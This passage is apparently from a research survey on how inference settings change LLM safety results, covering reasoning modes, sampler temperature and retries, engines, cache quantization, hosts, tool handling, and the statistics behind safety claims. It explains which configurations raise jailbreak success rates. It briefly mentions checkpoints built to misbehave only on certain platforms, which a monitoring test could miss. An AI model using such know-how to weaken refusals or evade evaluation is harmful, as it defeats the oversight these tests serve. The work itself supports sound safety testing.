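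Results can also change with the values passed to the correct template. Latif and colleagues used Qwen3's reasoning switch to compare the same weights with reasoning on and off at four model sizes. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe final answer in the first study and the attack success rate in the second.

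| Model | Requests | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | AILuminate and SORRY-Bench | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | AILuminate and SORRY-Bench | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | AILuminate and SORRY-Bench | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | AILuminate and SORRY-Bench | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | StrongReject | 3.1 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | StrongReject | 3.6 | 32.3 |
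| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | StrongReject | 0.5 | 53.7 |

Reasoning made every model less safe, by between 1.7 and 67.8 points. The smallest difference, for Qwen3 8B, was not quite statistically significant. Qwen's developers trained Qwen3 to work with reasoning on or off, whereas the DeepSeek models normally reason before every answer. Switching reasoning off may therefore push the DeepSeek models further from their usual behaviour. It also made them less capable, and the 7B model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 50.0% to 19.3%. A developer could therefore report a very low attack success rate with reasoning off, even though most people would use the model with reasoning on.

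The two studies also used different requests and judges, which affects the size of the difference. When SORRY-Bench's own judge scored Qwen3 8B on that benchmark, the gap between the two modes was 21.5 points. Counting harmful content in the visible reasoning as well as the final answer also widened the gaps for most model sizes.

The length of the reasoning also matters. Chen and colleagues limited how many tokens the DeepSeek models could spend on reasoning and found that the attack success rate on StrongReject fell as they tightened the limit. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high until the limit was very tight. Reporting only that reasoning was on therefore leaves out a setting that can affect the result.

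### Grok in May and July 2025

Two incidents involving Grok, xAI's assistant, showed how changes around a model can affect a system that millions of people use. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers posts there, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised stricter reviews of prompt changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

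On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. It said the update was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI singled out instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

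This evidence is observational. xAI investigated its own product, and nobody published rates of harmful answers from before and after each change. But if xAI's account is right, a safety evaluation of the weights alone would have missed both problems. The published system prompt might not have revealed the second problem in advance either, because the new instructions arrived through a code update and users' posts supplied part of the input.

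### Why the effects range from under 2 points to over 90

Two of the reasons are how close the model is to complying and how many tries the evaluator allows. In the hardware shop example, "Sorry" leads by 2 logits. Suppose the model also receives a plainly dangerous request, for which "Sorry" leads by 8 logits. The table shows the chance of compliance in one try and the chance of at least one compliance in ten independent tries.

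| Temperature | Lead of 2, one try | Lead of 2, ten tries | Lead of 8, one try | Lead of 8, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 16.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 71.9% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 95.6% | 1.8% | 16.6% |

Going from greedy decoding to the best of ten tries at temperature 2 raises the success rate on the shop's question from 0% to 95.6%. With the same model and formula, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 and taking a single answer changes almost nothing on the dangerous request.

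Real tests show a similar difference between scoring methods. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied how the grammatical form of a harmful request affects refusals. For Gemma 2 2B, the most effective form raised the attack success rate by 60 points when one success among ten sampled answers was enough, but by 24 points with a single greedy answer. The sampler changed along with the number of tries, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. Counting the worst of several answers makes sense when the concern is a determined attacker, but it overstates the risk for someone who asks once.

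The effect of sampler settings depends partly on the test requests. If a model firmly refuses almost all of them, changing the settings makes little difference. This helps explain why the settings had so little effect on the hosted models, most of which had low unsafe rates throughout. Models probably refuse disguised requests, such as those in WildJailbreak, less firmly, so a higher temperature would be more likely to change the outcome.

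Newer models are not always more robust than those from 2023. The 7B DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, released in 2025, failed on 70.9% of StrongReject requests with reasoning on. A model's refusal training, and the mode in which it took place, seem to matter more than its release date.

Extreme sampler settings can also degrade the text, which makes safety harder to judge. OLMo 3's unsafe rate barely changed until the temperature exceeded 1.0. Above that, the judges no longer agreed on whether the model was becoming more harmful or just less coherent. A study that stops at 1.0 and one that continues to 1.6 could therefore reach different conclusions about the same checkpoint.

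Huang and colleagues combined several of the conditions that produce large effects, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged ten answers per request, mostly from models that refused nearly all requests.

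## Do safety results change with the inference engine?

Safety results can change with the inference engine, although few studies have measured this directly. In the most carefully controlled comparison, Pape and colleagues ran each model with the same weights in six engines. One model's attack success rate ranged from 42.9% to 51.8%, while another's was 2.0% in all six.

### The same weights in six engines

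The study compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference engine, Hugging Face's Transformers. It used five checkpoints with 4 to 30 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, two ordinary Qwen3 models and two reasoning models (DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B).

The researchers held everything else as constant as they could. Every engine used the greedy, 16-bit, one-request-at-a-time setup described earlier and ran on the same kind of graphics processor. They applied the chat template from each model's tokenizer themselves, so that differences in how engines do this wouldn't affect the results. They averaged each score over twelve seeds.

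The main tests covered mathematics, science, factual knowledge and programming. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers gave two of the models adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. The table gives percentages for those two models. GSM8K is a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Engine | DeepSeek, GSM8K correct | DeepSeek, attack success | Llama, GSM8K correct | Llama, attack success |
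|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.47 | 48.9 | 84.23 | 2.0 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 48.2 | 84.15 | 2.0 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 47.3 | 84.53 | 2.0 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 42.9 | 74.30 | 2.0 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 47.1 | 84.23 | 2.0 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 51.8 | 83.85 | 2.0 |

DeepSeek's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points and its attack success rate by 8.9. Llama lost about ten points in mathematics when it ran in Ollama, but its attack success rate didn't change. The three Qwen3 models' GSM8K scores varied by less than 0.4 points. All five models' scores varied by between 3.5 and 8.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, but it has only 198 questions, so each question is worth about half a point.

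More answers also changed than the scores show. In Ollama, DeepSeek's final answer differed from the reference on more than 360 of the GSM8K problems, or 27%.

### Hidden defaults and numerical drift

The largest gaps came from defaults that changed the prompt or the choice of tokens. Ollama added an extra beginning-of-text token and applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, and LMDeploy also added the extra token for DeepSeek. The penalty can easily damage worked solutions because they have to repeat numbers and names.

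Turning off the penalty raised DeepSeek's GSM8K score in Ollama by 11.67 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.35. Together these gains exceed the 16.6-point gap, so either they overlap or fixing both would raise Ollama's score above the reference. In LMDeploy, removing the token raised DeepSeek's score to 78.24%, level with llama.cpp and SGLang.

The remaining differences came from rounding. Most of the engines use prefix caching, which stores intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. This changes the order in which the engine adds numbers. vLLM and SGLang also use CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of operations that the graphics processor replays as a unit.

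Engines also break ties between tokens differently. In the 16-bit format the study used, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/64 apart. If the hardware shop's model gives "Sorry" a logit of 20.003 and "First" a logit of 20.006, both round to 20. Transformers then always picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel search happens to return, so the model could refuse in one run and comply in the next, even with greedy decoding.

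| Cause | Largest change in a score | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra beginning-of-text token | 8.34 points (GSM8K) | The token numbers sent to the model |
| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 11.67 points (GSM8K) | The full sampler settings after defaults |
| Prefix caching | 3.54 points (GPQA) | Runs with the cache on and off |
| CUDA graphs | 1.52 points (GPQA) | Runs with the graphs on and off |
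| Tie-breaking in LMDeploy | 3.54 points (GPQA) | Repeated runs, and runs in another engine |

A declaration could have exposed both hidden defaults only if it recorded what the engine actually did. Describing the Ollama runs as "greedy decoding with the model's own template" would have been honest but would have left out the token and the penalty. Naming Ollama and its version would at least let a reader reproduce the error.

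A declaration can also state that prefix caching was on, but readers can't tell from that which answers will change. None of the numerical optimisations consistently raised or lowered scores. Evaluators have to measure the effect, and repeating a test in one engine isn't enough. DeepSeek's GPQA score didn't vary across twelve seeds within either llama.cpp or SGLang, but it differed between the two engines.

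### How strong is the jailbreak result?

The 8.9-point range depends heavily on Ollama, which had the lowest attack success rate and the lowest mathematics score. Pape and colleagues report corrected runs only for GSM8K and GPQA, so it isn't known how much of the jailbreak gap would remain without the extra token and the penalty. The mathematics results can't be used to estimate this, because the effect of the correction varies by task. Turning off the penalty raised DeepSeek's score by 11.67 points on GSM8K but only 1.52 on GPQA.

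Ollama's defaults may have made DeepSeek look safer by making it reason less. DeepSeek's GPQA answers in Ollama were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference answers, and Chen and colleagues found that limiting reasoning in this model family lowered its attack success rate. If the same thing happened here, a user who turned off the penalty to improve the model's mathematics would also make it easier to jailbreak.

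Without Ollama and LMDeploy, the range is 4.7 points, from 47.1% in SGLang to 51.8% in vLLM. Each engine's scores varied by only about a point between seeds, so the gap is unlikely to be run-to-run noise. But JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful behaviours. If the researchers used one prompt for each, 4.7 points is about five prompts, and another set of prompts might change the gap or even the order of the engines.

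The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks written in less common languages had a 96.0% success rate when scored by keyword search and 2.7% when scored by a Qwen3 model. Pape and colleagues used the same judge for every engine, which makes their comparison fairer, but the judge could still have scored the shorter Ollama answers differently.

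The safety finding therefore rests on one vulnerable model, one benchmark and one version of each engine. The engine, like sampler settings, probably matters less for a model that refuses firmly, as Llama did, than for one like DeepSeek, which complied about half the time.

The researchers varied the hardware and the temperature only for mathematics. The range for DeepSeek was 17.2 points on a different graphics processor and 16.3 points at temperature 0.7. Ollama had the lowest score both times, so these checks mostly show that its defaults lower scores under other conditions too.

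### Changing a setting inside one engine

Two people can run the same version of vLLM and still use different code for attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens to predict the next one. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched vLLM's attention backend from FlashAttention to FlashInfer and kept greedy decoding. The text changed on 52% to 55% of 256 GSM8K problems for Qwen3 8B, 43% for Mistral 7B and 39% for Llama 3.1 8B. Rerunning Qwen3 with the same backend changed fewer than 1% of its answers.

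Most of those changes did not affect whether the answer was right. With enough room to finish its answers, Qwen3 scored 90.2% with one backend and 92.6% with the other, a difference of about six problems. Verma also tested prefix caching on three models. It changed 34% to 47% of the texts but moved the average score by less than a point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right.

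Verma didn't test refusals. The median first difference between the two backends' answers came around character 224, and a model that refuses usually does so in its opening sentence, so many of these changes would probably come too late to affect whether it refuses. A reasoning model's decision to refuse is more likely to be affected because the model can write thousands of words before it starts its answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences early in such a model's reasoning can lead to a different line of thought.

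Two other studies did measure refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, examined batching, in which an engine processes several requests together. Batching can change how the engine rounds numbers. In tests of three small models, automatic scoring marked 0.51% of safety results as changed. A manual review of 63 candidate changes confirmed only 17, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. Many of the others were refusals worded differently.

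Kadadekar then reran 55 of the suspect cases. The change recurred in 22 of them with standard vLLM, but in none with an option that makes vLLM's arithmetic independent of the batch, which is good evidence that rounding caused the changes. In a wider test of 15 models, the share of changed results ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. For most of these models, batching would barely change a published attack success rate.

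Cache precision can matter far more. As an engine generates an answer, it uses a key-value cache to store intermediate results for every earlier token, and operators often keep this cache at lower precision to save memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights at 16 bits, changed only the cache's precision, and counted how many of a model's original refusals turned into compliance.

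vLLM offers two 8-bit formats for the cache. One, `fp8_e5m2`, can represent only quarter steps between 1 and 2, while `fp8_e4m3` can represent eighths. With the coarser format, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals, and with the finer one it lost 7.1%. An operator who declared "8-bit cache" would leave out a difference of 23 points.

Other models reacted differently. In simulations of a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost 90.3% of its refusals and Mistral 7B lost 15.2%, while Gemma 2 9B was safe down to 3 bits. Mistral's loss would be easy to miss because its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%. The refusal figures leave out requests that a model newly refused, so they don't give the net change in harmful answers. Still, they suggest that the 8.9-point range may understate how much real deployments differ, since Pape and colleagues kept the precision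 fixed.

### Hosts and routers

Customers of a hosting company can't see most of these settings, and a router can send their requests to several hosts. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) asked eight open models to classify sentences from British election manifestos by ideology. They sent each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, which passed the requests to 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels never changed at temperature 0.

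A sentence fails that test if even one of its 100 answers differs from the usual label. If each answer had a 1% chance of differing, only about 37% of sentences would pass, so the low figures don't mean that most answers were unreliable. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so choosing and naming one host would not have removed it.

*Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports a similar gap across eight models and five providers. At temperature 0 with fixed seeds, models accessed through a provider's interface reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for locally run models.

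In at least one case, changing the host undermined a published safety finding. The researcher Jozdien had reported that DeepSeek's R1 often produced illegible reasoning, which would make the model hard for people to monitor. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 science questions with a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original paper.

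Both hosts apparently served the model at 8-bit precision, so declaring precision alone wouldn't have explained the difference. The new host also gave more correct answers, especially on the questions where the original reasoning had been hardest to read. This suggests the first host had set up the model badly, although nobody identified the fault. Jozdien accepted that the paper didn't support some of its claims and said he should have compared the hosts' accuracy before choosing one.

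### Tool requests that never reach the model

Safety tests of agents often measure whether a model calls a tool to take a harmful action, such as deleting files. The engine has to put the list of tools into the prompt and recognise the model's calls. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same kind of tool request to small models in four engines.

| Engine | What happened with default settings |
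|---|---|
| Ollama | Rejected the request for Phi-3 and Gemma 3, and accepted it for Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.2 |
| llama.cpp | Ran all four model families |
| vLLM | Rejected the request for both models tested |
| SGLang | Accepted the request but returned any tool call as ordinary text |

When Ollama rejected a request and retries failed, the testing software saved a generic error message as the model's response. A simple count would give Phi-3 and Gemma 3 a score of 0% for tool use, although neither model had run. In a safety test, the same mistake would produce a perfect score, because a model that never receives a request can't take a harmful action.

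Even when the engine accepted the request, the way it presented the tools changed the results. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B made valid calls 23% of the time with Ollama's standard method and 82% when the researchers also described the tools in the prompt. Llama 3.2 did best with the standard method and the description together, at 82%, and fell to 44% with the description alone. Each figure comes from only eight task runs, which is too few to rank the models.

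The rejections are easier to establish because Ollama rejected those requests every time, and it did the same on two other tasks. Tang and Zheng used Ollama 0.30.8 and warn that another release may reject different models. They separated rejected requests from real answers by searching the transcripts for the testing software's error message.

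## When does a safety result carry over to an untested configuration?

A safety claim covers a set of configurations, whether or not the developer names them. Written out in full, it has this form:

for every configuration c in C, r(c) ≤ L

C is the set of configurations the claim covers, r(c) is the share of hostile requests that get a harmful answer under configuration c, and L is the limit on r(c). If a model card reports "fewer than 1% harmful answers" without defining C, readers will probably assume the claim covers whatever configuration they are running.

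A single bad configuration makes a "for every" claim false. If C contains every combination of five engines, three system prompts, four temperatures and two precisions, it has 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 120 configurations. Testing one of them supports the claim for that configuration, but the developer needs a further argument for the other 119.

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out arguments of this kind in a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They call anything that would undermine the argument a defeater. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers couldn't tell what was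 in C, because it was unclear whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They worked mainly from public documents, so Google DeepMind may have had a fuller definition that it didn't publish.

### How much one test can establish

Suppose a tester sends 300 independent hostile prompts under one configuration and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate under that configuration is below about 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n after n trials with no harmful answers.

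The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as clean trials accumulate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1% and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the same rule, showing this would take three billion clean trials.

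The prompts also have to be independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't, because many are variations on the same template. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 templates, ten prompts from each and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Prompts that an expert adapts to each previous answer aren't independent either, so a sequence of a hundred counts as only one trial.

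Comparing the failure rates of two configurations takes more prompts than putting a bound on the failure rate of one. A tester who wants an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 1,140 prompts per configuration. Sending the same prompts to both configurations can reduce this number. If 3% of prompts give different results in the two configurations, about 590 prompts are enough.

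Small tests often can't show whether a safety result carries over. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared two altered builds of Qwen2.5-3B on 150 prompts and found a difference of 4.0 percentage points. Given the margin of error, the true difference could have been anywhere from 9.3 points in the same direction to 1.3 points in the other, so the researchers had to rerun the comparison on every prompt.

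The table shows what it would cost to test all 120 configurations.

| Goal | Prompts per configuration | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| Show that one configuration's rate is below 1%, repeated for each | 300 | 36,000 |
| Show with 95% confidence that all 120 rates are below 1% | 775 | 93,000 |
| Tell 2% from 4% in each | 1,140 | 136,800 |

The first two rows assume that no harmful answers appear. The second row needs more prompts because testing 120 configurations makes it more likely that at least one gives a misleading result by chance. If every configuration had a true harmful-answer rate of 1%, about six of the 120 would still produce no harmful answers on 300 prompts.

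A large developer could run tests of any of these sizes. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers for their study of hosted models. But the number of configurations, C, grows quickly. Adding a reasoning switch and three values of the repetition penalty raises it from 120 to 720, and customers can write any system prompt.

### When the outputs are identical

If a new configuration gives exactly the same answer as the tested one to every request, its harmful-answer rate must also be the same, so no new safety test is needed. A deployer can sometimes make this argument for part of the configuration. For example, after moving a chat template from one file to another, the deployer can check that the engine still receives the same token IDs.

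The argument that a safety result carries over usually fails when the engine, hardware or batch changes, because rounding can alter answers even at temperature 0 (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026, *When LLMs get significantly worse*).

Comparing a sample of answers is still useful. Suppose a tester sends 300 representative prompts under both configurations with greedy decoding, and every answer matches. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of similar requests would get a different answer, so the harmful-answer rate could rise by at most about one percentage point. This comparison doesn't require a judge model, and if only a few answers differ, a person can read them.

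At higher temperatures, answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the two configurations need to have the same output probabilities instead. Some engine features, such as speculative decoding, are designed to preserve these probabilities. A small model proposes tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them by a rule that in theory leaves the final probabilities unchanged. Kübler and colleagues explain that, in practice, rounding makes the distinction between methods that preserve the probabilities and methods that don't less clear.

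### No worse by more than a stated margin

When the answers differ, a developer can try to show that the harmful-answer rate hasn't risen by more than a set margin, which has to be fixed before the test. Singh (2026) stresses in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that finding no difference isn't enough, because a small test may miss even a large one.

For example, suppose a tester sends the same prompts to a model under an old and a new configuration. In both tests below, the answer changes from safe to harmful on 2% of prompts and from harmful to safe on 1%.

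| Prompts | Newly harmful | Newly safe | Chance of a result this bad if nothing has changed | Upper limit on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 4.9% | 1.9 points |

The fourth column uses a one-sided form of McNemar's test, as Kübler and colleagues recommend. The test looks only at the prompts whose result changed and checks whether more of them got worse than chance would explain. The last column gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the increase in the harmful-answer rate.

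With 100 prompts, the tester finds no significant difference but can't rule out a rise of 3.8 points. With 1,000 prompts, the new configuration is significantly worse, yet it passes a test with a 2-point margin. The choice of margin therefore matters as much as the statistics. A 2-point margin would allow a harmful-answer rate to triple from 1% to 3%.

The number of prompts needed depends on the margin m and on p_d, the share of prompts whose result changes:

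n = p_d × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

With the number of prompts this formula gives, a new configuration has an 80% chance of passing if it is as safe as the tested one. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between models on capability tests, and in the median comparison 12% of results changed. At that rate, a 2-point margin requires 1,855 prompts and a 1-point margin about 7,420. Singh uses the formula to plan two-sided equivalence tests, where the chance of passing is only about 60% because the new configuration has to pass two tests. A safety claim needs only one test, because only an increase in harm matters.

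Developers rarely meet this standard when they claim that a compressed model matches the original. Singh audited 16 such claims and found that no developer had stated a numerical margin in advance.

The test also has to measure safety directly. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quality scores and refusal rates on harmful requests for six small models at different levels of compression. In nine cases, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A deployer who checked only quality would probably have approved the worst case, a compressed Llama 3.2 1B that scored 8.5 points higher on a measure of text quality while its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

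Margins can also add up. If five engine updates each pass a test that allows the harmful-answer rate to rise by less than 1 point over the previous version, the rate could still rise by almost five points in total. A developer can avoid this by comparing every update with the configuration used in the original safety test.

### Why similar averages don't settle the adversarial case

Two configurations can have the same average score and fail on different requests. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 0.58 points on a mathematics benchmark, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between them and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Of 145 public comparisons with identical averages, 128 had different results on individual questions.

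In a safety test, changes like these could help an attacker. Suppose two configurations each give harmful answers to 2% of requests, but to different requests. Someone who can use both could get harmful answers to 4% of the requests, even though the average rate is the same for each configuration.

Testers can't easily predict which requests a configuration change will affect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs in the models' outputs, such as low confidence, that could predict which answers would get worse when a new model version replaced an old one. No single sign worked across all six benchmarks.

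Averaging over several models can hide even larger changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models with and without scaffolds, the software that splits up tasks and manages calls to a model. On average, two of the three scaffolds passed a test with a preset margin of 2 points. The third, map-reduce, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Averaging those two changes would show a 1-point improvement.

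Part of the map-reduce effect came from the test format, because the scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. This changed the task as well as the configuration. Even so, a developer couldn't have predicted Opus's result from Llama's. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. At 1% per attempt, it is 63%. A new configuration could therefore pass a test with a 1-point margin and still give a persistent attacker a much higher chance of success.

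Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model may refuse one request every time and comply with another almost every time, so repeating a request helps an attacker less than the formula suggests. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. The average success rate for a single attempt therefore isn't enough to predict how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Testing a sample, or searching for the worst configuration

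A developer who can't test all 120 configurations could test a random sample. If a sample of 47 all pass, and each test gives the right verdict, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than five of the 120 are bad. That supports a claim about most configurations, but not the original claim about all of them. If exactly one is bad, a random sample of 30 has a 25% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the developer would need to test 114.

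Testers can cover every pair of settings, such as each engine with each temperature, by running 20 systematically chosen configurations out of the 120. This would catch a problem caused by any two settings together, but it could miss one that occurs only with a particular combination of engine, temperature and system prompt.

Assuming that an untested configuration will behave like a similar tested one is risky. *HindsightBench* (2026), a test of whether models use knowledge of later events when making decisions set in the past, ran Qwen3.6-27B at three precisions. One of its main measures was 19.3 points at 8 bits and 17.2 at 4 bits, but only 5.6 at 16 bits. Someone who had tested only the 8-bit version might have expected the result to carry over better to 16 bits than to 4 bits, since 16-bit precision involves less rounding. The benchmark doesn't measure harmful answers, but the same assumption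 could fail in a safety test.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a few strong deviations can change the overall judgement of whether a system is safe. A developer can build a checkpoint to misbehave only on certain platforms, so tests on other platforms do not reveal the problem.

An attacker who can choose the configuration will look for the one with the highest harmful-answer rate, so a tester might do the same, as Huang and colleagues did with sampler settings. Finding a configuration whose rate exceeds the claimed limit disproves the claim, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret.

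Kaur's analysis shows how much evidence of safety a search provides when it finds nothing. Suppose a search would find a problem 90% of the time in an unsafe model and raise a false alarm 10% of the time in a safe one. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the false-alarm rate were 85%, they would fall by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate the 90%, the tester has to run the search on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their tests do on them.

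Searching for the worst configuration can also exaggerate its harmful-answer rate. Suppose all 120 configurations have a true rate of 2%, and the tester tries 300 different prompts on each. The highest measured rate will usually be 4% or more by chance. The tester should therefore rerun the worst configuration on new prompts before reporting its rate.

### Naming a few configurations and blocking the rest

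A developer can also make C smaller. It can test three configurations, name them in the model card and limit its safety claim to those, rather than claim that the model is safe in 120. If the developer hosts the model itself, it can reject requests that use any other configuration, as Anthropic does when a customer asks Claude Fable 5.1 for a non-default temperature. The developer then needs no statistical argument about untested configurations because users can't reach them. However, customers lose settings they may have good reasons to use.

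This works only if the configuration stays the same. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that testing a product offers little protection if its maker doesn't control later changes. They recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and which changes would require a new evaluation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly argues that safety cases need attention throughout a system's life.

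*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a typical safety case leaves some residual doubt. A developer could state such doubt about an inference configuration directly, for example by writing "We haven't tested this model with a compressed cache."

### A safety check that changed without warning

A November 2026 study shows how a result can stop applying even when the deployer changes nothing. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise children from their voices, a check that a product might use to decide which safeguards to apply. The researchers gave each model recordings of children under 13 and asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were.

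In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated an average age of 36.8 for a group of children aged 5 to 10 whose true average was 7.4. The researchers spent months investigating differences in the recordings before they found the cause. Version 0.4.0 of Google's client library, the software that sends requests to the model, had encoded the audio twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string. It still returned confident estimates and described mature adult voices. After the researchers switched to version 2.0.0 of the library, Gemini's estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

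Both versions of the library sent requests to the same model, so a safety claim that named only "Gemini 2.5 Flash" would have applied to both, even though the age check worked in only one of them.

In May 2026, during the study, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model refused every time it was asked whether a child was over 13 or over 18, in 924 attempts at each question. It also never gave an age. The researchers couldn't rule out that the audio had failed to reach the model.

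The error rate depends entirely on how the product handles these refusals, so it doesn't measure whether the model can recognise a child. gpt-audio misclassifies no children as adults if the product treats a user as a child whenever the model refuses, but misclassifies all of them if the product treats the user as an adult.

The study also measured the effect of repeated attempts. With background noise, Gemini misclassified a child as over 13 in 6.1% of its answers. Each child's recordings went through the check 27 times, and 67.9% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 82%. It was lower because some children were misclassified repeatedly, but a child who could keep retrying would still have had a good chance of passing.

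Stewart and colleagues conclude that a safety validation describes "one model endpoint on one date". An endpoint is the address to which a product sends its requests. They recommend testing the full path from input to answer, naming the endpoint, library versions and test date, and repeating the test on a schedule. The study covered only children under 13 and tested the age check alone, so it doesn't give the error rate of a complete product. It has stronger evidence that results can become invalid without warning, because the researchers captured the faulty requests and watched the endpoint change.

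### Who should retest?

Fraser and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should cover "all generation parameters available to the user", including extreme combinations. One view is that the developer should run these tests, because it usually has the test prompts, the judges and the computing power, and one test can serve every customer. Requiring this would also encourage developers to remove settings they don't want to test.

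A safety result is hard to apply to downloaded models because no developer can test every inference engine, system prompt and compressed copy that someone might later use.

The other view is that whoever changes the configuration should retest. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety card whose results apply "only to this specific release". Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations. The proposal is mainly about changes to the weights, but the reasoning also fits a change of engine or system prompt, because only the deployer knows the final configuration.

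*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tests and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or prompt template changes. The tests check for problems such as weakened refusals and don't require identical text. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that deployers block an update until it meets their own safety and performance standards.

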